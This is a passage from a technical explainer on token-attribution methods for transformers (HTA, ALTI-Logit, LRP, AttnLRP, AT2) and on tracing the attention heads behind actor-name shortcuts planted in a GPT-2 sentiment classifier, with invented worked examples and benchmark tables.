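| Morgan Freeman (Good) | Negative | 0.3% | 10.6, 11.1, 11.2 |

Late heads still write the label and early MLPs still feed them, but the particular heads differ. Head 11.2, the most important one in the main experiment, is missing from all three Sandler rows. A list of Label Heads from one trained model therefore can't be used to tell which heads matter in another, even when both started from the same GPT-2.

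The rows for Sandler and Freeman at 0.3% have no head in common, although the two actors were the Bad and Good actor of the same pair and the results presumably come from a single model. Someone who searched with only one of the names could miss the heads that matter most for the other.

Fine-tuning may have reused some heads that already attended to names. Wang and colleagues identified 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that copy names to the output in the original GPT-2 small. Head 10.0 appears three times in the table, and 9.9 was among the leading heads in a run with a rarer shortcut. However, an overlap of two heads is weak evidence of reuse.

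Eshuijs and colleagues also report that frequent shortcuts activate only a few components, while rarer ones involve more. They suggest that a model dedicates specific components to a shortcut when it sees enough examples. For the rarest shortcuts, the spread over many components may instead be mostly noise, because the effect is so small that there is little for path patching to find. In their experiments, Sandler's name raised accuracy on negative reviews by only 2 to 3 percentage points at frequencies of 0.01% and 0.03% (about two and seven reviews), compared with 17 to 26 points at 0.1% and above. Consistent with this explanation, the most important head responded to shortcut names and random names in the same way at low frequencies.

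### Decision heads in larger models

Work from 2026 finds that small sets of heads also drive decisions in much larger models, though not always through the same mechanism. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong option. They replaced one component's output in the persuaded run with its output from a run with a neutral passage. In Llama-3 8B, replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head. One or two heads also dominated in models from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families, and the MLPs contributed much less in all four families. These averages cover only cases where persuasion had clearly changed the answer (277 of 1,179 pairs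 for Llama), so they do not describe a typical prompt.

Sun and colleagues call these decision heads. Restoring only the Llama head's attention pattern, without changing its values, gained 42 of the 47 points. The head copies whichever answer option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by redirecting its attention.

Head 11.2 in GPT-2 attends to the actor's name itself, whereas the Llama head attends to the answer options. Earlier heads read the persuasive words and change the vectors at the options, so the words affect the Llama head indirectly. Tracing the decision to tokens by looking at what this head attends to would therefore turn up an answer option rather than the words that caused the error. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the heads that read facts are in earlier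 layers than those that select a premise.

Saha Roy provides the random control that the GPT-2 study lacks. For each kind of choice in a diagnosis code, disabling eight of Qwen3-14B's 1,600 heads removed between 62% and 78% of the model's preference for the token it had chosen. Copying those heads' outputs into a different patient's summary restored between 48% and 69% of the original choice. Eight random heads had almost no effect in either test.

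Heads found on artificial inputs can also matter for ordinary text. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. They then disabled those heads on a plain-language task in which the model had to say which of two states more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

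In all of these experiments except the rhyming couplets, the model expresses its choice in a single token, as GPT-2 does with "A" and "B". This makes the choice easy to measure and may partly explain why so few heads carry it. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism applies when a model writes out its answer freely.

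## Tracing a head's output back to the tokens it read

Path patching finds the heads behind a shortcut by swapping one name for another, so it works only if someone already suspects the name. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which Eshuijs and colleagues introduced, requires neither a suspected name nor a second version of the review. It takes the heads that push the model most strongly towards a label in a single run and splits their output at the end of the prompt into one score per token position. If those heads pushed the model towards "positive" mainly because of Morgan Freeman's name, the name should get the largest score in that direction.

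### Deriving the score

The derivation starts from the equation for a head's output. At the last position $T$, head $h$ writes

$$\text{head}^h_T = \sum_{j \le T} a^h_{Tj}\, x_j W^h_{VO}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the head's layer. The logit difference is linear, so the LD of a sum is the sum of the LDs, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its LD by the same number. Taking the LD of both sides therefore gives

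$$LD(\text{head}^h_T) = \sum_{j \le T} a^h_{Tj}\, LD(x_j W^h_{VO})$$

Each term on the right belongs to one position. HTA adds up the terms for a position over a selected set of heads, $H_\tau$:

$$\text{HTA}(j) = \sum_{h \in H_\tau} a^h_{Tj}\, LD(x_j W^h_{VO}), \qquad H_\tau = \{\,h : |LD(\text{head}^h_T)| > \tau\,\}$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how strongly a head must push towards one label to be included. The condition uses the absolute value, so heads that push towards "negative" count as well as those that push towards "positive".

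The factor $LD(x_j W^h_{VO})$ is the logit difference the head would write if it gave all its attention to position $j$. It measures the position's "label content", which is how much label information the position holds in a form this head can use. The attention weight $a^h_{Tj}$ is the share of that content the head moves to the end of the prompt. A position gets a high score from a head only if it holds label content and the head attends to it.

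A position's label content for a head is the dot product of the residual stream $x_j$ with a vector that is fixed for that head, $W^h_{VO}(W[A] - W[B])$, so the same position can have different label content for different heads. A dot product of this kind could plausibly capture sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captured most of the sentiment information in a range of models, including GPT-2 small.

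HTA counts only the part of each token's contribution to the head's output that separates the labels "A" and "B", and its sign shows which label's score that part raises relative to the other. Simpler scores don't isolate this part. Attention weights alone don't show what the head moves from each token. Ferrando and colleagues describe a partial fix, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector at that position after the head's matrices have transformed it. But a long vector may raise the scores of "A" and "B" equally, which doesn't affect the choice between them.

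The other difference is that LD uses two labels. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a score for a single output token mixes several reasons for producing it, such as grammar and meaning. In ActorCorr, the word "LABEL:" at the end of the prompt presumably raises the scores of both letters because a letter has to come next. The subtraction in LD removes what the two scores have in common.

The split by position is older than HTA, and Ferrando and colleagues credit it to a 2023 paper. HTA adds head selection and the idea of using the result to look for shortcuts.

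### A worked example with two heads

The numbers below are invented. Two heads read three tokens from the Freeman review, and as before, values above zero favour "negative".

| Head | Token | Attention | Label content | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | Freeman | 0.6 | −4.0 | −2.40 |
| Head 1 | dozed | 0.1 | +3.0 | +0.30 |
| Head 1 | off | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Head 2 | Freeman | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.60 |
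| Head 2 | dozed | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.00 |
| Head 2 | off | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.30 |

Head 1's contributions add up to −1.95, a push towards "positive", and the name accounts for all of it. The head attends more to "off" than to "dozed", but "dozed" contributes twice as much because it holds more label content.

Head 2's contributions add up to +0.7. With a threshold of 1, HTA keeps Head 1 and drops Head 2, even though Head 2 gives half its attention to "dozed" and gets more than three times as much from that word as Head 1 does. The scores then depend heavily on the threshold:

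| Token | HTA with a threshold of 1 | HTA with both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman | −2.40 | −3.00 |
| dozed | +0.30 | +1.30 |
| off | +0.15 | +0.45 |

The name looks eight times as influential as "dozed" with the threshold, but only a little over twice as influential when both heads are included. Selecting heads by their net effect can therefore hide large contributions that cancel out. This is an inference from the formula, and how often it matters in a trained model has to be tested.

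Cancellation is likely in anti-correlated reviews, which matter most here, because the name and the rest of the text push the prediction in opposite directions. A head that reads both may have a net effect near zero. Suppose that a third head takes −1.5 from "Freeman" and +1.2 from the rest of the review. Its net effect is only −0.3, so the same threshold drops it, and the scores omit a substantial contribution from the shortcut.

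A lower threshold would keep such heads but also include many with small effects. One could also select heads by the sum of their absolute contributions, which is 2.85 for Head 1 and 1.90 for Head 2. That rule would include heads whose contributions are large but always cancel, so it isn't clearly better. Neither rule excludes a head that favours "A" on every input.

Contributions can also cancel after the selection, when HTA adds a position's scores across heads. If the name contributes −2 through one selected head and +2 through another, its total score is zero. The full table of heads and positions is worth keeping because the total doesn't show this cancellation.

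Apart from the constants discussed below, the scores add up to the selected heads' combined logit difference. The model's final logit difference also includes contributions from the embedding, the MLPs and the heads below the threshold. The table in the example covers only two heads, so it doesn't show that the name determined most of the model's prediction. Leaving out the MLPs' direct output is probably harmless for the actor names in ActorCorr, because path patching found no MLP with a significant direct effect.

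### Computing the scores from one forward pass

HTA needs one forward pass and no gradients. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, gives pseudocode for nearly the same calculation. During the forward pass, the program stores each head's attention weights and its value vectors, which are the compressed vectors $x_j W_V$ in the head's smaller space. It then avoids expanding them to the full width of the residual stream by moving the output matrix to the other side of the product. For HTA, this gives

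$$LD(x_j W_{VO}) = (x_j W_V) \cdot \big(W_O\,(W[A] - W[B])\big)$$

The vector on the right of the dot is the same for every position, so the program computes it once per head. In GPT-2 small, it has 64 entries. For a prompt of 100 tokens and all 144 heads, the label content takes 14,400 dot products of length 64, or fewer than a million multiplications. The forward pass takes several billion, so the attribution adds very little computation.

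Path patching takes far more computation, because it repeats its last pass for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Eshuijs and colleagues compare HTA's scores with those of LIME and Integrated Gradients, two established attribution methods that also run the model many times for each text.

Unlike HTA, the pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* scores the single most likely next token, so it lacks the benefit of comparing two labels. It also adds up the contributions of every head in every layer. Because it has no threshold, it can't leave out a head like Head 2, but the sum includes all the heads that have nothing to do with the choice.

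A name usually takes up more than one token. The causal mask prevents the vector at "Morgan" from containing anything about "Freeman". The vector at "Freeman" can reflect both words, so most of the name's score will probably fall on its last token. Summing the scores over the whole name gives a fairer comparison with other words.

### What the formula leaves out

LayerNorm matters for HTA at two points. The first is before a head reads the residual stream, when GPT-2 normalizes the vector at each position, dividing it by its own standard deviation. This causes no error as long as $x_j$ in the formula is the normalized vector, which the forward pass has already computed.

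The LayerNorm before the unembedding subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Baroni and colleagues note that every step except the division can be folded into a neighbouring layer. Anyone computing HTA should first fold these steps into the unembedding matrix, because the learned weights differ between dimensions and leaving them out could change which token scores highest.

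The division is less of a problem because all the scores describe parts of the same final vector, at the last position, and so share a divisor. Leaving out the division doesn't change the order of the tokens within a review or the ratios between their scores. But it makes scores from different reviews harder to compare, and makes a fixed threshold stricter for some reviews than for others.

HTA only divides up what a head wrote and does not predict the effect of removing it, so the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured is not a reason to reject it. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), readings of individual neurons without LayerNorm differed from the neurons' direct effects under path patching only in magnitude, and path patching also reproduced the readings of whole MLPs and attention heads. The study examined a different task, number comparison, but it supports using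 such readings to compare components or tokens.

The formula also omits biases, which are learned constants. GPT-2 adds a bias $b_V$ to every value vector, and since a head's attention weights add up to 1, the head writes $b_V W_O$ at every position, whatever the text. Token scores that leave out the bias don't add up to the head's logit difference. Including it, as a program does when it uses stored value vectors, divides the constant among the tokens in proportion to the attention each receives, so a token with no label content of its own can get a score just because the head attends to it.

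The start of the prompt is another source of constants. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of the heads in an original GPT-2 model put at least 30% of their attention there. ActorCorr's prompt always begins with the same instruction, and under the causal mask, the vectors for that instruction are identical for every review. Their label content is therefore fixed for each head, and only the attention on them varies. Even when the first token has a high score, it contains no information about the film.

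The most important omission is the reason the head attended where it did. HTA takes the attention weights as given, although they depend on the whole text. In the invented example, suppose that someone replaces "Freeman" with a neutral name that has no label content, and that Head 1's attention to the name falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If nothing else about the other two tokens changes, the softmax splits the remaining 0.8 between them in the old ratio of 1 to 3:

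$$0.2 \times 0 \;+\; 0.2 \times 3.0 \;+\; 0.6 \times 0.5 \;=\; +0.90$$

The head's output moves from −1.95 to +0.90, a change of 2.85, but HTA scored the name at only −2.40. The other 0.45 comes from attention that the original name had drawn away from "dozed" and "off". HTA can't show this effect because it scores only what each position contributed to the head's output.

The gap is modest here but would probably be much larger for the Llama head that Sun and colleagues studied, because persuasion changes that head's output mainly by redirecting its attention.

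### Why a full stop can get a high score

According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the main limitation of HTA is that it scores token positions, and the vector at a position may hold information from many earlier tokens. An invented example is the sentence "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." Heads in the early and middle layers can collect the sentence's meaning at the full stop. If a Label Head then reads the full stop, HTA gives the score to that position, although the label content came from "drags" and "flat".

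Tigges and colleagues found this kind of gathering in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and measured whether the model assigned more probability to a positive or a negative next word. Using path patching, they found a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads at the end of the prompt read the sentiment directly from "incredible" and "enjoyed". Others read it from the second "movie", where heads 7.1 and 7.5 had written it. HTA would attribute part of the prediction to "movie", even though the word is neutral and appears in every prompt.

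The effect also appears in natural text. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the residual stream everywhere on SST film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. When they removed it only at commas, the model lost 36%. A large part of the information the model used to classify the reviews was therefore stored at tokens with no sentiment of their own.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports an even stronger dependence in GPT-2, on a question-answering task. In layers 7 to 11, the model still performed well when the researchers set the vectors at almost all positions to zero but kept those at full stops and question marks. Performance collapsed when they zeroed only the punctuation. Zeroed vectors are unlike anything that occurs in normal use, so the collapse may overstate how much GPT-2 relies on punctuation. The good performance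 with almost everything else zeroed is stronger evidence of that reliance.

Those layers include all the leading heads that path patching found on ActorCorr, which are in layers 9 to 11. HTA therefore reads the residual stream at a depth where its content at a position may have little to do with the token there. The problem may be smaller in some other models. The punctuation study found that punctuation was enough only in the first and last layers of the DeepSeek model it tested, and only in layers 12, 15 and 17 of the Gemma model.

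A model's representation of an ordinary word also changes with context. Tigges and colleagues measured the sentiment represented at negated words in GPT-2 small, using 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the sentiment at "doubt" and similar words changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they estimated the sentiment direction. A late head that reads "doubt" in this sentence may therefore pick up support for "positive". HTA would report this support correctly but attribute it to "doubt" alone, and a reader who saw only the highlighted word would probably think the model had misinterpreted the word.

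Actor names are relatively easy to trace, because head 11.2 seems to read the features that matter at the name's own position. But if the sentiment in the rest of the review is spread over several words and punctuation marks, the name can have the highest single score even when the other tokens together contribute more. One can check for this by comparing the name's score with the sum of the scores over the rest of the review.

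A high score on a name doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut, though. Tigges and colleagues list names, along with punctuation, among the tokens where sentiment information accumulates. In an invented review that begins "A tedious mess, even with Morgan Freeman", the criticism comes before the name, so the vector at "Freeman" can contain information from it. HTA might then give the name a score in favour of "negative" that has nothing to do with the actor. Replacing the name with a random one of the same token length would show whether this had happened, because a score that came from the earlier words should largely remain after the replacement.

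HTA can also underestimate the contribution of the actor's name. Later tokens, such as a pronoun or the full stop at the end of the sentence, can pick up information about the actor, and a Label Head may read it from there. A shortcut may then appear as a high score on punctuation. Finding the word behind such a score requires tracing contributions through the earlier layers as well. ALTI-Logit is designed for this, and *LaTIM* (2025) describes it as tracing token contributions through the residual stream up to the final prediction.

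## Following contributions from inner positions to the original words

When HTA gives a high score to a full stop, the words responsible appear earlier in the text. Finding them requires working out what went into each vector at each layer.

### HTA as a special case of an older score

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, developed a score called Logit and then a correction for mixed vectors, ALTI-Logit. Logit assumes that each position keeps representing its own token in every layer. For each position $j$, it adds up what all the heads in all the layers carry from there to the last position, measured by the effect on the predicted token's logit. The contrastive version subtracts the same quantity for a second token. With the two label tokens and the notation used for HTA, this gives

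$$\text{Logit}_{A-B}(j) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{l,h}_{Tj}\; LD\!\left(x^{l-1}_j W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

where $x^{l-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$. HTA is the same sum over the selected heads only. If the threshold is low enough to include every head, the two scores are identical except for details. Ferrando and colleagues keep the bias terms and write LayerNorm into the formula as a fixed linear step, while Eshuijs and colleagues leave both out.

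Eshuijs and colleagues do not cite this work, so readers have to compare the equations to see the resemblance. The resemblance is useful because tests of Logit are also evidence about HTA, at least where a few heads account for most of the effect.

### The ALTI-Logit correction

ALTI-Logit drops the assumption that a position represents only its own token. It treats each vector as a weighted mix of the vectors one layer below:

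$$x^l_i = \sum_j c^l_{ij}\, x^{l-1}_j, \qquad \sum_j c^l_{ij} = 1$$

The share $c^l_{ij}$ estimates how much of the vector at position $i$ came from position $j$ in layer $l$. It takes into account how much each position's transformed vector contributes to the attention block's output, not just the attention weights. Multiplying the tables of shares from successive layers, $M^l = C^l \cdots C^2 C^1$, gives the share $m^l_{js}$ of each input token $s$ in each inner vector. ALTI-Logit then divides every Logit contribution among the input tokens according to these shares.

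Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the last step with the prediction of "time", as in "once upon a time". Two inner vectors contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of one and a quarter of the other, so its score is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

The remaining 8 goes to the other words in the mix.

An invented film review shows the multiplication across layers. Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at "Freeman" is entirely "Freeman", the vector at "dozed" is 30% "Freeman" and 70% "dozed", and the vector at the full stop is 20% "Freeman", 50% "dozed" and 30% the full stop itself. In the second layer, the full stop takes 10% from the position of "Freeman", 40% from "dozed" and 50% from itself. The share of "Freeman" in the result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.53 for "dozed" and 0.15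 for the full stop. If a Label Head then takes a logit difference of +2.0 from the full stop, ALTI-Logit assigns 0.64 to "Freeman", 1.06 to "dozed" and 0.30 to the full stop.

One could apply the correction to HTA by splitting the contributions of the selected heads in this way. This would require keeping each layer's scores separate until the end, because the shares differ between the inputs of layer 10 and layer 11.

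The example also shows a weakness for anti-correlated reviews. A share measures how much of a vector came from a word, regardless of which label the word supports, so all the words in the mix receive credit with the same sign. Here "Freeman" gets +0.64 in favour of "negative", even if the model treats the name as praise and the full stop favours "negative" despite it.

### When the correction helps

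Ferrando and colleagues tested both scores on grammar tasks where a rule identifies the word that should determine the answer. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for instance, the model should prefer "has" to "have" because of "report". For each sentence, they sorted the tokens by score and divided 1 by the rank of the first correct token. They then averaged the results over all sentences to get the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence counts as 1 if its first correct token ranks first, and as 0.25 if it ranks fourth.

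On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit raised this measure from 0.802 to 0.949 for verbs that follow a distracting noun, but lowered it from 0.951 to 0.807 for nouns that must agree with "this" or "these" across an adjective, where the evidence is about two tokens back. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that tracking the mixture helps most when the evidence is far from the prediction.

Distance alone does not explain the results, though. In the Mary and John task, the evidence is about 15 tokens away on average, yet both scores reach a perfect 1.0. In that task, late heads in GPT-2 small read the name directly at its own position, so no correction is needed. The same may be true of head 11.2 and the actor's name, so the correction probably matters more for the sentiment in the rest of the review.

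### What ALTI-Logit loses at the MLPs

ALTI-Logit does not trace contributions back through the MLPs, which causes two separate losses.

ALTI-Logit leaves each MLP's effect on the logit at the last position as a single number, not attributed to any word, which can hide real evidence. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP neuron that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", and ALTI-Logit does not connect its effect to either word. As with HTA, this loss is probably small on ActorCorr.

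The other loss occurs at the actor's name, where the MLPs add the features that the Label Heads later read. ALTI-Logit calculates its shares from the attention blocks and the residual connections around them, so the shares don't reflect what activated the MLP. Suppose the vector at "Freeman" is half name and half earlier words, and an MLP adds a feature meaning "positive" only because of the name. ALTI-Logit still gives the name just half the credit. Because an MLP works on one position at a time, this error can only affect how credit is divided among the words already in that vector.

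### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces contributions through the MLPs. It starts with a logit or a logit difference at the output and passes this quantity, called relevance, back one layer at a time to the input tokens. Total relevance stays the same in every layer, except for what the biases absorb. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for each kind of layer.

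In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to output $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of that output. A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by nearly zero. Unlike ALTI-Logit's shares, the fractions can be negative. For example, if an output has a value of 2 and a relevance of 2, and the name contributes −1 to its value while the other words contribute +3, then the name receives a relevance of −1 and the other words +3. LRP can therefore show when the name and the other words have opposite effects within the same vector.

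At an MLP's activation function, each neuron passes its relevance unchanged from its output to its input, and the linear rule then applies again. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of LRP for transformers left out this step, so it is worth checking whether a software package includes it.

Inside an attention head, an attention weight multiplies a value vector, and LRP must divide the credit between them. The standard version for transformers treats the weights as constants and assigns all the credit to the values, as HTA does. If only the direct route from a head to the output is counted, LRP's rules give each position the same score as HTA, apart from biases.

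AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, gives half the relevance to the value and half to the attention weight. In the earlier example, Head 1 took −2.40 from "Freeman". AttnLRP would send −1.20 to the value vector and −1.20 back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced the weight. Words that direct a head's attention can then receive credit, which matters for heads like the Llama one that Sun and colleagues studied. The softmax rule is an approximation and does not keep the total relevance exactly constant.

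| Method | Attention weights | Traces back through MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and HTA | constant | no, stops at the heads' input |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | no, follows attention and residual connections |
| LRP | constant | yes |
| AttnLRP | receive half the credit | yes |

All four can treat the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant.

### Is it better to hold attention constant?

AttnLRP explains more of the computation, but its scores depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, splitting the relevance equally at each step gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting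 any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

Attention also multiplies three quantities, the queries, keys and values. In simplified attention without a softmax, the multiplications can be done in either order, and You and colleagues found that the choice of order changed the scores of a small image classifier. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so the team only suggests that the same problem may occur there.

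They also compared both versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a token changes the output. On BERT models trained for sentiment on SST and IMDB, LRP with constant attention agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. This partly supports HTA, which mostly reads late heads, but BERT is an encoder, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2.

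Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing either word may change the model's output little because the other remains. AttnLRP scores better than constant attention on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of importance, so which method ranks higher depends on the test.

### A benchmark on 29,000 sentences

Arras and colleagues were the first to compare ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP directly. Their benchmark has about 29,000 natural English sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Each method explains the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and the subject counts as the correct word to attribute it to. They scored only sentences where the model chose the right form.

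They built a new dataset because they found an error in the 2023 evaluation. For natural sentences, Ferrando and colleagues had treated the first subject as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the new annotations, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The error casts doubt on the earlier figures for natural sentences, but not on those given above for short constructed sentences.

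The table shows mean reciprocal ranks from the new benchmark. ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | BERT base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 | – |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.705 |
| Gradient | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 | 0.718 |
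| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.149 |

ALTI-Logit is best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP is best on both Llama models, by wide margins. Model size matters much less than model family. Arras and colleagues do not know why, since the architectures share most of their components. They note that on Llama, ALTI-Logit gives high scores to the special token that marks the beginning of the text as well as to the subject. This would lower the subject's rank, but it can't explain why AttnLRP does comparatively badly on GPT-2.

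The comparison also depends on the measure. LRP scores slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small (0.367 against 0.342) when the measure is the fraction of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. That fraction is below one half for every method and model, so even a method that ranks the subject first usually assigns most of the positive relevance to other tokens.

The benchmark scores methods on the assumption that the model relies on the subject. This is reasonable for correct answers, but a model can also pick the right verb form because a nearby noun happens to have the same number. A method that correctly identified that noun would score lower, so the benchmark can't show which method is best at finding shortcuts.

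### Learning which heads to trust

AT2 takes a different approach, introduced by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It learns from experiments how informative each head's attention is, without analysing what the head writes. A word $s$ gets the score

$$\text{AT2}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\; a^{l,h}(s)$$

where $a^{l,h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the word while the model produces its answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient, one per head.

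To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example texts and, 32 times for each text, hid a random half of the tokens so that no head in any layer could attend to them. Each time, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens predicted these probabilities as closely as possible. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Afterward, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights.

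AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly on summaries and question answering. It consistently did better than gradients and than attention averaged over all heads, and the averaged attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text, which takes at least 32 forward passes per text. Compared with that method, AT2 saves enough computation to make up for its training after about 2,000 texts. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

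AT2 uses the coefficient where HTA uses the label content, and the coefficient is the same for every word. A head that attends equally to "Freeman" and "dozed" therefore adds the same amount to both scores, even if it extracts praise from one and criticism from the other. For Head 1 in the earlier example, AT2 would give "off" three times the score of "dozed", reversing HTA's order.

Rare shortcuts could also be a problem. If a shortcut name appears in 0.3% of reviews, a random training sample of 2,000 contains about six reviews with that name, so the coefficients would mostly reflect the heads that matter for ordinary reviews. Adding reviews with suspected names to the sample should help, but this requires knowing which names to suspect.

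AT2 only partly solves the full stop problem. Its experiments hide original words, so the measured effects include everything later tokens picked up from those words. But the score still uses attention to positions, and if no head at the end of the prompt attends to "drags", no choice of coefficients will give "drags" a high score. Scoring whole sentences avoids much of this, because a sentence usually contains both the word and the full stop that picked up its meaning. AT2 works well for sentences even when trained on single tokens, and one can sum HTA scores over a sentence for the same reason.

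### Successors from 2026

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to extending HTA through the whole network. LTP starts with the unembedding vector of the predicted token. At each layer, it calculates which direction in the layer's input would have produced the same effect, until it reaches the embeddings. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction propagated to its position. HTA takes the first of these backward steps when it multiplies $W_{VO}$ by $W[A]-W[B]$. LTP continues through the MLPs, queries and keys, and needs one forward and one backward pass. Its backward steps are linear in the starting vector, so it could presumably start from the difference between two labels.

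Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring words with zeros, varied how many words they replaced, and summarized the resulting probabilities of the correct answer as a single value, where lower is better. LTP achieved 69.3 and the next best method 79.7, while replacing random words gave 84.4. This is promising, but the comparison omits ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP, and zeroed embeddings are unlike normal input.

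Other recent work applies the older rules in new ways. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the logit difference between two tokens to analyse failures on realistic benchmarks. The paper accepts that AttnLRP does not preserve the total exactly, in return for more faithful scores. The backward method of Chen and colleagues can also start from a logit difference, and it saves work by following only contributions above a threshold. Grad-ELLM, described in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines attention with gradients but keeps only positive influences, so on an anti-correlated review it would hide the words that counted against the model's answer.

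### Choosing a method

For GPT-2 and a shortcut like an actor's name, HTA is a sensible start because it identifies both the heads to deactivate and the positions they read. If the high scores fall on names or opinion words, more tracing may add little. If they fall on punctuation or neutral words, ALTI-Logit is the best-tested next step on GPT-2, and it takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

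LRP is the better choice on GPT-2 when the question involves the MLPs. It is also better when words of opposite sentiment may have mixed in one vector, because it can give those words scores of opposite sign. However, it did somewhat worse than ALTI-Logit at ranking the subject of a sentence. On Llama models, AttnLRP's clear lead on the benchmark makes it the default, especially if the shortcut may act by redirecting attention.

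LRP has become easier to implement. Arras and colleagues show that both versions can run as ordinary gradient calculations after changes to a few layers, which made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that automatic differentiation already keeps, which should make LRP easier to adapt to new architectures.

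AT2 suits someone who has thousands of texts to screen and mainly wants to know which passages affect the answer. It saves no computation compared with HTA, and it does not show which label a word supports. For a model outside the GPT-2 and Llama families, there is little basis for choosing a method in advance. Testing the methods on a small set of texts with a planted shortcut would be a better guide than either family's benchmark scores.

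## Checking whether the attribution finds the shortcut

On the subject-verb benchmark, researchers had to assume which word the model relied on. ActorCorr doesn't require this assumption, because swapping the actor's name changes the models' accuracy by tens of percentage points. Eshuijs and colleagues could therefore check whether HTA, LIME and Integrated Gradients give high scores to a name known to be a shortcut.

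### The same review with two names

Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen positive reviews. Every method scored each review twice, once with the Bad actor's name and once with a random name of the same gender and token length. This gave each method 1,000 scores for a name the model had learned to associate with "negative" and 1,000 for names without that association. The less the two sets of scores overlap, the better the method detects the shortcut.

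A name usually has several tokens, and Eshuijs and colleagues tried combining the tokens' scores by taking either the sum or the maximum. They used absolute values, which don't show which label the name supports. A method that wrongly treated Adam Sandler's name as evidence for "positive" could therefore do as well on this test as one that identified the correct label.

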